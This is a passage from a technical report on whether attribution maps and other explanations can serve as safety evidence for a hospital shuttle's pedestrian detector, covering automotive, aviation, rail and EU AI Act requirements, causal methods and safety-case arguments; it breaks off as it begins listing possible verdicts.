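Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of people working with attribution maps. Of these, 47 compared people who had maps with people who did not. Maps improved performance in at least one respect in 26 studies, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. The counts add up to more than 47 because many studies measured several outcomes.

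The evidence favoured maps most for finding faults in a model, which is what a readiness check requires. Maps made people more likely to notice that a model relied on a spurious feature and less likely to recommend a biased model. In interviews, professional developers said maps helped them form and test hypotheses about the features a model uses. Maps were less useful for understanding errors. Müller describes three experiments in which people had to predict a classifier's output. Maps helped them detect a bias and understand how the model distinguished similar classes, but did not help them understand why it often misclassified certain images.

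Maps can also create unwarranted confidence. When a map highlights a sensible area, people tend to infer that the prediction is correct, and in several studies maps made them agree with wrong predictions more often. In one study, maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Some developers stopped searching once a few examples seemed to reveal a fault. An assessor who sees 50 maps centred on pedestrians may therefore trust the shuttle's detector more than its test results justify.

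It is uncertain how far these findings apply to safety assessors. At least 62% of the studies used laypeople, only 6% used AI experts, and barely half reported any statistical analysis. Müller also found that automated scores typically don't match how much a map helps people, so a map with a good deletion score won't necessarily help assessors make better decisions.

Changing how people review the maps may help. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that merely showing an explanation can increase trust, and recommends making users answer questions such as why the system might be wrong. The shuttle's assessors could also write down their verdict on the test results before seeing any maps. The team could then mix in some maps from a scrambled detector. If the assessors find those equally convincing, their opinion of the real maps is not evidence.

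### Checks before filing an explanation as evidence

The weaknesses of attribution maps matter less if the team uses them only to suggest hypotheses. A false alarm about zebra crossings costs the team some time to investigate, but does not put an unsafe detector on the road. The team needs stricter rules when it wants to cite an explanation in the safety case. It could require the following:

1. **A testable claim.** The document states what the explanation is supposed to show, such as "the detector finds pedestrians equally well with and without a crossing".
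2. **The right model.** The maps come from the exact version that will run on the shuttle, after conversion. Retraining or converting the model again makes them out of date.
3. **A fair sample.** The team chooses the images at random within each slice before seeing any maps, and files all of them. It also records the method and its settings, including the baseline.
4. **Sensitivity to the model.** The maps change when the team scrambles the weights. The team measures the change numerically and keeps the signs, since maps can look alike when the values have changed.
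5. **Known faults and false alarms.** The team trains one copy of the detector to rely on a planted feature and another without it. The method has to highlight the feature in the first copy and should not do so in the second.
6. **Better than random.** The maps beat random ones on deletion and insertion, for both class and box position, with at least two ways of replacing the removed pixels.
7. **A second method.** The team repeats the analysis with a method that works differently and reports any disagreement.
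8. **A direct test.** The team changes the feature in the image, with a control edit elsewhere, and confirms the result on new recordings.

The direct test matters most. A team that has not done it should record the explanation as an open question, even if the explanation passes every other check. The safety case can cite a successful test result even when the maps that prompted the test were poor.

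Maps that show nothing suspicious do not show that the detector is free of spurious features. The team can report only how many images it searched and what share of planted faults its method found. If the method found 6 out of 10, it could easily have missed a fault like the one at the crossings.

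## What do standards and regulators accept as evidence?

The shuttle's team has so far chosen its own tests and set its own rules for citing explanations. An outside assessor will also ask which standards the team followed and what the law requires. A law such as the EU AI Act binds the companies it covers. An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law, an authority or a customer requires it, but a company that ignored one might find that decision hard to defend after an accident. Guidance from a regulator or a university shows what an assessor is likely to expect, but following it does not guarantee approval.

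### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), then look up the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in a table. The table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

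Suppose the hospital shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian. The pedestrian could die (S3), people cross the shuttle's path every day (E4), and there is no driver to intervene (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, so the braking function needs ASIL D.

This rating applies to malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts the model's weights. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), applies if the detector runs as designed and still misses a child at dusk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers from Qualcomm, shows how differently the two standards can treat one component. In its example, a car has a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, so the car offers the feature and the driver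 accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

The engineers rate this event S2, E2 and C2, for a total of 6, so it is QM under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still requires the team to assess the remaining risk because both severity and controllability are above zero. A perception component can therefore need safety evidence even when its functional safety rating requires no special measures.

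ISO 21448 requires a criterion for acceptable risk and measurable targets for each class of scenario. The team can base the criterion on an established principle, for example that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Engineers at Qualcomm give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example limit. By the rule of three, a team would need about 3 million kilometres without such an event to show at 95% confidence that the system meets this limit.

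ISO/PAS 8800:2024 supplements both standards for components that contain AI. The team derives safety requirements for the AI system and tests the model, together with the processing before and after it, against them. It then checks that meeting these requirements makes the whole vehicle safe enough. A modified AI system needs approval again before it returns to service, so the shuttle's team could not install a retrained detector without a new approval.

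The specification leaves developers to set the figures. The Qualcomm engineers wrote sample requirements for software that decides whether a vehicle is inside its operational design domain (ODD). One of them requires at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours. The software produces at least five outputs per second, or at least 180,000 in ten hours. If each output counts as a classification, 99% accuracy at that minimum rate would allow 1,800 errors, while the second limit allows one. The percentage would then be redundant, and a team that tested only against it could accept a component that makes 1,800 times as many errors as the second limit allows.

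The three documents also differ on explainability. *Output Type Before Quality* takes only the order of development stages from ISO 26262. It derives two needs from ISO 21448: to list the triggering conditions and, after an incident, to decide whether the trigger was already known. ISO/PAS 8800 goes furthest. It lists explainability as a safety-related property, and its rules for safety analysis require the team to identify how a triggering condition leads to an AI error and then to a hazard. For the shuttle, a low sun might overexpose the image, causing the vision component to miss a pedestrian and the shuttle to fail to brake.

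### AMLAS

The University of York published its *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) in 2021. Nobody has to follow it unless a contract or an authority requires it. It divides the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping:** the team describes the system, its surroundings and the part the model plays in its safety.
2. **Safety requirements:** the team turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
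3. **Data management:** the team collects data for training and testing.
4. **Model learning:** the team trains the model and chooses between candidates.
5. **Verification:** the team shows that the chosen model meets the requirements from stage 2.
6. **Deployment:** the team integrates the model into the system and monitors it in operation.

The readiness check corresponds mainly to verification. The team tests the model on data the developers did not use, and can add formal verification if the model is small enough. Each stage also produces part of the safety case, so a good test result is not enough on its own.

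### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions across all industries. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text. The report puts AI technology in Class I if developers can apply existing functional safety standards to it, for example because engineers can understand and check every parameter. Neural networks are usually too complex for this, so their developers need other evidence.

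Much of that evidence concerns the test data. The table applies the report's four criteria to the shuttle.

| Criterion | Question for the shuttle's team |
|---|---|
| The data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis. | Are there images of people stepping out from behind a parked ambulance? |
| For each risk, the data cover all reasonable variations of the situation. | Do these images show adults, children and wheelchair users, by day and after dark? |
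| For each situation, the data are large and diverse enough. | Are there enough independent encounters to show the required failure rate? |
| Results stay stable under changes that a person would consider unimportant. | Does the detector still find the same person in a different coat? |

The report recommends testing human detection on a large database and calculating the database's size from the target failure rate and the confidence interval. It also says that a single metric can hide safety problems. So a shuttle team that had calculated its sample size and reported recall for each slice of the data would already have much of what the report describes.

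The report is more cautious about explanations. In theory, if engineers could fully explain a model's behaviour, they could treat the model as Class I and apply the existing standards, but the report describes this as impractical for many current systems. It describes heat maps as useful for understanding why a model made a decision, especially when its behaviour differs from what the developers intended. But an explanation of a network's middle layers cannot justify a safety claim by itself, because unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate it.

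The report also lists questions for judging an explanation, including whether the intended reader can understand it and whether it is correct, complete and reproducible. An explanation can be clear and coherent yet inaccurate, as the tests with scrambled models showed. An assessor following this report could accept the shuttle's attribution maps as supporting evidence, but not in place of test results.

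BSI, the British standards body, says industries find it hard to adopt AI because the general functional safety standards do not fully cover it. ISO and IEC are therefore developing a technical specification, TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

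### Aviation

EASA's W-shaped development process consists of two Vs side by side. The first V leads down from the requirements through data management to training, then up to testing the trained model. The second leads down to converting the model for the aircraft's computer, then up to testing the converted model and a final check against the requirements. EASA calls the evidence from this process learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA's initial guidance covered only Level 1 applications, which assist people.

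Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (2024) extended the guidance to Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. The paper is not binding, and EASA states that it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. However, EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

The concept paper puts explanations for developers under AI assurance, together with explanations for use after operation, and explanations for operators under human factors. Developers and operators need different information. In the aircraft braking aid, for example, if an attribution map shows that the model detects No Entry signs by the grass behind them, an engineer can collect better training images. The same map would be useless to a pilot with three seconds to react, who needs to know that there is a sign ahead and whether the system is working properly. The team has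 to show that both explanations are faithful to the model, and that pilots make better decisions with theirs.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority could put to an applicant. They include:

- Does the validation evidence cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions?
- How did the applicant select and label the data, and do they represent the conditions of use?
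- How has the applicant verified that the model performs well on new inputs and is robust?
- How does this evidence relate to the safety assessment of the aircraft?

The same paper states that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It does not specify a method.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the individual areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work includes the first proposal but not the second. It also includes a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, advanced automation, where the human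 user may be remote or absent.

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to meet these objectives. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been developing a joint standard for this, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA intends to draw on the standard when it completes its list of accepted methods. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, whereas EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave 31 December 2026. A team that planned its work around the 2025 draft should compare that draft with the latest version before the readiness check.

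### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, including on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for systems built into regulated products, but the EU has since amended the Act to postpone both dates. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026.

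The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment and education among the fields in which these systems are used. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety legislation, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

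The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component to AI that is likely to endanger people or property. A pedestrian detector that controls the brakes clearly affects safety, but a program that only optimises the shuttle's timetable would not automatically count as high-risk.

Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under each sector's laws. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law for this purpose, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements. EASA's rulemaking therefore matters more to an aircraft manufacturer than the 2028 date.

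If the shuttle needs approval as a road vehicle, its manufacturer should watch the rules for vehicle approval. If it counts as machinery, the amended Act refers the manufacturer to the safety rules for machinery. In either case, the Act does not specify how to test a detector, so the technical evidence will have to come from elsewhere.

### Rail and space

Rail has a binding procedure for judging risk but no complete set of rules for machine learning. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, describe how the German railway company Deutsche Bahn applies the procedure to a robot with five cameras that inspects trains from below. One of its tasks would be to spot damage such as a torn electrical connection. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a company can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways:

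- **Follow a recognised code of practice.** Deutsche Bahn could use the railway software standard EN 50716 for the conventional software, but found no comprehensive rulebook for the trained model.
- **Compare the system with an existing one.** Walter and Hegemann knew of no comparable system that had replaced human inspection.
- **Estimate the risk explicitly.** Deutsche Bahn chose this for the model and derived its own safety requirements, which the supplier has to meet.

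The requirements include data quality, labelling, testing, monitoring and a shadow experiment, in which a new system runs alongside the existing process without making the decisions. An aircraft manufacturer can start from EASA's objectives for machine learning, whereas Deutsche Bahn had to write many of the equivalent objectives itself and justify them under a general risk regulation.

Rail engineers are also stricter about explanations. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, written by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. It argues that the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model that people can understand directly, such as a linear model or a small decision tree. This would probably rule out every model that performs well enough at detecting people on the track from camera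 images. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that even decision trees quickly become too complex to follow in real applications.

In space projects, European customers such as the European Space Agency select standards from a common set called ECSS and make them binding on the supplier through the contract. The supplier of a vision component for a satellite therefore has to agree with its customer on what evidence to provide, while an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a certifying authority.

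### Association and intervention

ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to identify chains of cause and effect, but most explanation methods only show what correlates with an output. To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the shuttle's team compares 1,000 images taken in rain with 1,000 taken in dry weather, each showing one pedestrian.

| | In rain | In dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| After dark | 80 of 800 missed (10%) | 20 of 200 missed (10%) |
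| Daylight | 2 of 200 missed (1%) | 8 of 800 missed (1%) |
| All images | 82 of 1,000 missed (8.2%) | 28 of 1,000 missed (2.8%) |

Rain is associated with almost three times as many misses because the team happened to record most of its rainy images in the evening, and the detector misses more in the dark. In the same lighting, it does no worse in rain than in dry weather. If the team intervened by spraying water in front of the camera and changed nothing else, the miss rate would stay the same.

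A structural causal model can predict the result of such an intervention from recorded data. It consists of a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a formula for each effect. In this example, there is an arrow to misses from darkness but not from rain. To predict what would happen if it always rained, the program fixes the weather and leaves the lighting as it was. Half of the 2,000 images are dark, so the predicted miss rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. The prediction for dry weather is the same, which means rain has no effect.

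The prediction is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. If the team had not recorded the lighting, the program could have drawn an arrow from rain to misses and predicted an effect that does not exist.

### Scoring explanation methods against the standards

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA examined which explanation methods can supply the evidence that standards require. From AMLAS, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, they derived 19 criteria for seven stages of development and operation. One criterion for hazard identification is that the method's output contains a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. They then judged which criteria the output of each of six types of method could in principle satisfy.

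| Method | Output | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Diagram of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Route by which a cause reaches an output | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Change that would alter the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning trace | Reasons that the driving model itself outputs | 3 | 9 | 7 |
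| Grad-CAM | Heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The researchers scored the methods at each stage, giving two points for each criterion a method satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8. The structural causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. The researchers call causal methods necessary where the gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also met that threshold, with a gap of 50% at each stage.

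Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages, including model verification, where the readiness check falls. SHAP and Grad-CAM are both admissible at that stage, so the shuttle's team could file heat maps from its readiness check. The team would need another type of evidence to explain an accident or to show which conditions are missing from the training data.

The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers read the standards. They take "causal" to mean a claim about interventions, while an engineer might accept a well-reasoned account of how a failure developed. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. A criterion that requires a directed path almost guarantees full marks for a method whose output is a diagram of arrows. The researchers scored the methods without outside raters. Lowering any single score by one step does not change their three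 verdicts, but this does not test whether the criteria are right.

The scores also depend only on the type of output, so a causal diagram with every arrow pointing the wrong way would still meet the criterion for a directed path.

### The causal model in practice

The researchers tested three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving system that plans a path from camera images and gives written reasons. They used 1,996 real driving clips, each in one clean version and 39 disturbed versions. The seven types of disturbance were brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly covered sensor.

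The structural causal model linked only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the planned path, plus fog when the statistical threshold was less strict. A simple comparison of the clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven disturbances, including the three that the model missed at both thresholds. *Output Type Before Quality* calls this comparison correlational, but the researchers had added the disturbances to the same clips themselves, so it was in effect an intervention. It worked better than the causal model fitted to the data.

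The researchers also looked at silent failures, in which a disturbance moved the end of the planned path by more than a metre while the written reasons stayed the same. SHAP listed the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases. In one case, extra brightness moved the end of the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model identified a later symptom instead of the cause. Automatically diagnosing the disturbance from its later effects gave the right answer 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common answer.

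These results come from one driving system that plans a path, so they may not carry over to a pedestrian detector. But they suggest that the shuttle's team should rely more on direct tests than on a fitted causal model. Painting over the zebra crossings was an intervention, so the drop in recall that followed is causal evidence even under the strict reading, at least for those edited images.

### No pass mark for explanations

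The standards set numerical limits for safety but not for explanations. The railway standards, for example, limit dangerous failures of a function at the highest integrity level to fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends checking whether explanations are adequate for the required confidence, but gives no threshold. *Output Type Before Quality* sets out criteria for hazard identification, monitoring and incident investigation that include "quantified effect size" but no minimum accuracy for the estimate. In aviation, Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives for defining a model's operational design domain, but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them.

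The shuttle's team therefore has to set its own threshold if it wants to cite an explanation as evidence. It might require its method to find at least 9 of 10 planted faults, but it would have to justify that figure by the harm a missed fault could cause. Finding 9 of 10 would still be weak evidence, since the lower 95% confidence bound on the detection rate is only about 61%. If the team uses the maps only to decide what to test next, it doesn't need a threshold.

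## How are test results and explanations combined into one decision?

No standard sets a pass mark for explanations, so the shuttle's team cannot treat the attribution report as one more test. The team has to write an argument that states what each piece of evidence supports. Someone then has to judge whether the argument is strong enough to justify putting the shuttle on the road.

### From the top claim to the evidence

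Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. In their notation, the argument is the explanation of why evidence or a set of narrower claims justifies a claim. The claim "The shuttle is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the team breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one at the lowest level. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way of drawing safety cases, has similar elements and also shows the context in which a claim should hold.

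The shuttle's top claim is that the bus can share the hospital's roads with pedestrians at 25 km/h at an acceptable risk. Its context is the ODD, the exact version of the software and the hazard analysis. One of the claims below it is that misses are rare enough in the ODD. Suppose this means at most 2 missed pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, an invented limit that assumes a separate short-range sensor can also stop the bus. The claim rests on five narrower ones:

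| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| In encounters like those in the test, the component misses at most 2 pedestrians in 10,000. | Test report: no misses in 15,000 encounters | Many encounters come from the same few drives, so they are not independent. |
| The test encounters resemble those on the site. | Comparison with visitor counts and weather records | The data lack a group that uses the site, such as wheelchair users. |
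| The labels are right. | Second set of labels for a random sample, made without seeing the detector's output | Annotators and detector overlooked the same pedestrians. |
| The bus runs the tested version. | Matching digital fingerprints | Someone updated the software after the test. |
| The component does not need a cue that can be absent within the ODD. | Attribution report, with tests on edited images and new recordings | Recall drops when the team removes a cue, such as a zebra crossing. |

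The attribution maps support very little on their own. Almost all the evidence for the last claim in the table comes from the tests with edited images and new recordings. Those tests would still support the claim for the cues they covered if the team removed the maps from the file.

The team also has to justify the step from the five narrower claims to the broader claim they support. Bloomfield and colleagues call this justification a side claim, and note that outlines of safety cases often omit it for brevity. Here, the side claim is that if all five claims are true, misses will be rare enough in service. That is doubtful if the hospital opens a new wing next year, so the team needs a sixth claim about how it will detect changes to the site.

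Teams can start from published patterns, which are reusable pieces of argument. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) offers several for machine-learning components. *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues, 2020) provides one for arguing that such a component implements its safety requirements.

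A well-drawn diagram can still contain a poor argument. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out that GSN gives little guidance on whether evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) recommend writing successive versions of the argument instead, starting during data management. If the shuttle's team had written the last claim in the table at that stage, it would have known to collect images of pedestrians away from crossings.

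### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

Ward and Habli's pattern starts from the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The team has to support this claim in three ways:

- **Right method:** the explanation is of the type the team needs and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** the right people receive it at the right time and in a setting where they can use it.
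- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

In the readiness check, the engineers and the assessor need explanations that help them find faults that recur across thousands of images. Grouped maps with measured attribution shares suit them better than a few single pictures. An accident investigator would need an explanation of one particular output.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that detects retinal disease. One neural network turns an eye scan into a map of tissue types, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can inspect the tissue map alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition, because the tissue map is part of how the system works. But neither network is itself interpretable, so clinicians cannot see why the first one labelled a tissue as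 it did. The shuttle's equivalent would be a log of the boxes that the detector sends to the braking software. The log would show that the shuttle failed to brake because the software received no box, but not why the detector missed the pedestrian.

The pattern helps a team notice that it has made an explanation for the wrong audience. But it does not define how faithful an explanation must be, and Ward and Habli left evaluating the pattern with practitioners to future work.

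*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, by Jia and colleagues, examines a model that helps clinicians decide when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. It builds part of a safety argument in which a test or an explanation supports each claim, and concludes that explanations are valuable evidence but "not sufficient" to assure safety.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to two documents that England's health service already requires, the hazard log and the clinical safety case. The proposal is conceptual, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. The hazard log is a sensible place to record a suspicious map. The shuttle's team could enter "may depend on zebra crossings" and keep the entry open until a direct test shows whether it does. Gigiu also proposes using explanations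 of individual outputs to help verify the model, which is riskier because a map can look sensible without showing what the model actually relied on.

### Is thorough testing enough?

Some medical researchers doubt that explanations should play any part in approving a model. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) describes how explanation methods can fail when doctors make decisions about individual patients. The paper presents rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and cautions against requiring explainability.

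*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people may wrongly dismiss a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know. For example, if the maps for the shuttle's detector highlighted the kerb beside each pedestrian, an assessor might reject the detector even if it found people equally well without a kerb, and the hospital might end up with a worse one.

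In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between testing and explaining a "false dichotomy". In their view, thorough evaluation should be the default, and whether a model also needs explanations is a separate question. They add that explanations can help by revealing an implausible model before a slow, expensive clinical trial begins.

*Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) is more sceptical about such screening. It accepts that explanations can describe how a model works, but considers them of limited use for judging whether the model is consistent with real causes. Cinà and colleagues themselves concede a difficulty that applies to every camera-based system. If a map highlights a kidney, the viewer cannot be sure that the model recognised a kidney, because single pixels have no meaning, whereas a highlighted blood glucose value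 is much easier to interpret.

Another objection is that an explanation simplifies the model and must therefore misdescribe it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the reply that the ideal gas law also simplifies reality and still explains how gases behave. The comparison is fair only if the simplification makes correct predictions. Scientists have tested where the gas law holds, and the shuttle's team would have to do the same for its maps.

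*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had attribution maps. This is good evidence that maps can help experts who review each output, but a driverless bus brakes without anyone first reviewing its detections.

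The sceptics are right about what counts as proof in a readiness check, because no explanation map can replace missing test encounters. But validation can miss a spurious feature, as it did with the zebra crossings. Testing the shuttle's detector at a second hospital would not reveal that it relies on crossings if pedestrians there also mostly used them. Explanations can suggest which test cases are missing. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues accept using explanations to study a model's general behaviour, which is how the shuttle's team uses them. The two sides therefore disagree more about explaining individual diagnoses than about readiness checks.

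### When tests and explanations agree or conflict

Suppose 1,000 detectors have passed their performance tests, but 200 of them depend on a dangerous spurious feature. An explainability analysis flags 60% of those 200 and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 800, which are sound.

| | Dangerous spurious feature | Sound | Share with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the analysis | 120 | 80 | 60% |
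| Not flagged | 80 | 720 | 10% |

If the shuttle's tests pass and its explanations look sound, the team can release the component for the ODD it tested. In this example, the clean analysis has reduced the risk of a hidden spurious feature from 20% to 10%. That is useful, but a 10% risk is still far too high to justify testing fewer encounters or skipping a slice, so the release has to rest on the test results.

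If the tests pass but the maps point to a spurious feature, the team should delay the release and test the detector without that feature. The team should not reject the detector outright, because in this example 60% of flagged detectors depend on such a feature but the other 40% are sound. If recall holds up without the feature, the team can record the result and continue.

If recall falls, the next step depends on whether the feature can be absent within the ODD. People often step into the road away from a crossing, so a detector that needs a crossing to recognize them has to be retrained. If the detector instead needs dark asphalt behind a pedestrian, and every road on the site has it, the team might write dark asphalt into the ODD as a condition, release the detector, and test it again before the hospital resurfaces a road.

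An explanation is most useful when the tests fail and it shows why. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* lists finding the causes of a model's flaws as one use of explanations during verification. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds only 89% of pedestrians after dark, and the maps for those it finds mostly highlight the reflective strips on staff jackets. The team edits the strips out of some images, and recall falls further. The team now knows to collect night images of people in ordinary clothes, retrain the model and test it on new encounters. Without the edited images, it might have retrained the model to fix the wrong cause and used up another set of test data. Knowing the cause makes the fault easier to repair, but the component has still failed the test.

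The hardest case is a failed test with no visible cause. Suppose the component misses 12 pedestrians in 15,000 encounters, or 8 in 10,000, which is four times the limit. The missed people vary in age, location and weather, and the explanation maps show nothing unusual. The team should first look for errors in the labels, the matching rule and the converted model. If the misses are real, the team cannot release the component. It also cannot justify a narrower ODD, because it doesn't know which conditions to exclude. It can search for more failures in simulation until it finds a pattern, or try a different model.

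A team can restrict the ODD without explaining the failures if it can describe where they occur. If all 12 misses had happened in rain, the team could exclude rain without knowing why it makes the detector fail. It would then have to test the component on new encounters in dry weather, because it chose the restriction to fit those 12 misses.

### Why an average would mislead

Clear explanation maps don't make up for missed pedestrians, but averaging scores for the two kinds of evidence lets one offset the other. Suppose a team scores both from 0 to 100. Detector A finds 89% of pedestrians after dark and gets 97 points for its explanations, for an average of 93. Detector B finds 99% and gets 75 points, for an average of 87. Detector A ranks higher even though it fails the 98% requirement. Giving the test results more weight could reverse the order, but the team has no way to derive the right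 weights.

An average also cannot represent how an explanation affects a test result. When the team discovers that its detector depends on crossings, the measured recall of 98% is still correct for the test images, but the team can no longer assume that the detector will do as well on the rest of the site. Jia and colleagues keep six dimensions separate in a spider diagram, which is hard to turn into a single score.

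A simple rule works better than combining test results and explanations into one score. A suspicious explanation can delay a release, but a failed test still counts as a failure however good the explanation is.

### Recording doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, explicitly handles reasons to doubt part of the safety case, known as defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as the component repeatedly missing wheelchair users on a trial drive. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as a test set in which nearly everyone is on a crossing.

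The team records each defeater next to the claim it affects, then must answer it with new evidence, change the system, or explicitly accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest finding defeaters by building a counter-case, an attempt to show that the claim is false. For example, one engineer could spend a week using the team's own reports to argue that the shuttle will fail to detect pedestrians.

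According to Chen and colleagues, the aim is "indefeasible confidence", a state in which no credible new information would overturn the safety judgement. A team can never prove that it has reached this state, but it can show who looked for defeaters, how, and what they found. Chen and colleagues also list confirmation bias and the handling of remaining doubts among the method's unsolved problems. A company that writes its own list of defeaters, for example, may favour those it can easily answer.

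### Putting a probability on the argument

Some researchers want to calculate confidence. Chen and colleagues describe a framework that combines statistical evidence about a machine-learning component's reliability into a probabilistic safety argument. Bloomfield and colleagues show how a team could adjust its initial confidence in a claim for each remaining doubt, but they call the necessary "calculus of confidence" a research topic. In many cases, they expect the team simply to judge whether significant doubts remain.

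The calculation is difficult because the result depends on how the claims are related, which the team rarely knows. Suppose each of the five claims in the shuttle's argument has a 95% probability of being true. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they are always true or false together, it is 95%. If no two of them are ever false at the same time, it is 75%.

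The inputs are also uncertain. The team can calculate the sampling error in its test, but the probability that the test encounters resemble those at the site is largely a matter of judgement. The calculation also omits any doubt the team has not thought of, so a careless team can end up with a higher figure than a careful one.

Rough probabilities can still help a team decide what to work on. Suppose the team is 95% confident in the test result and 80% confident that the data represent the site. Treating these as independent probabilities, which is a simplification, gives a combined confidence of 76%. Extending the test from 15,000 to about 23,000 encounters without a miss would raise confidence in the result to 99%, but combined confidence only to 79%. If better site records instead raised confidence in the data from 80% to 95%, combined confidence would reach 90%, so the team should improve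 those records first.

### The possible verdicts

The readiness check can end in five ways:

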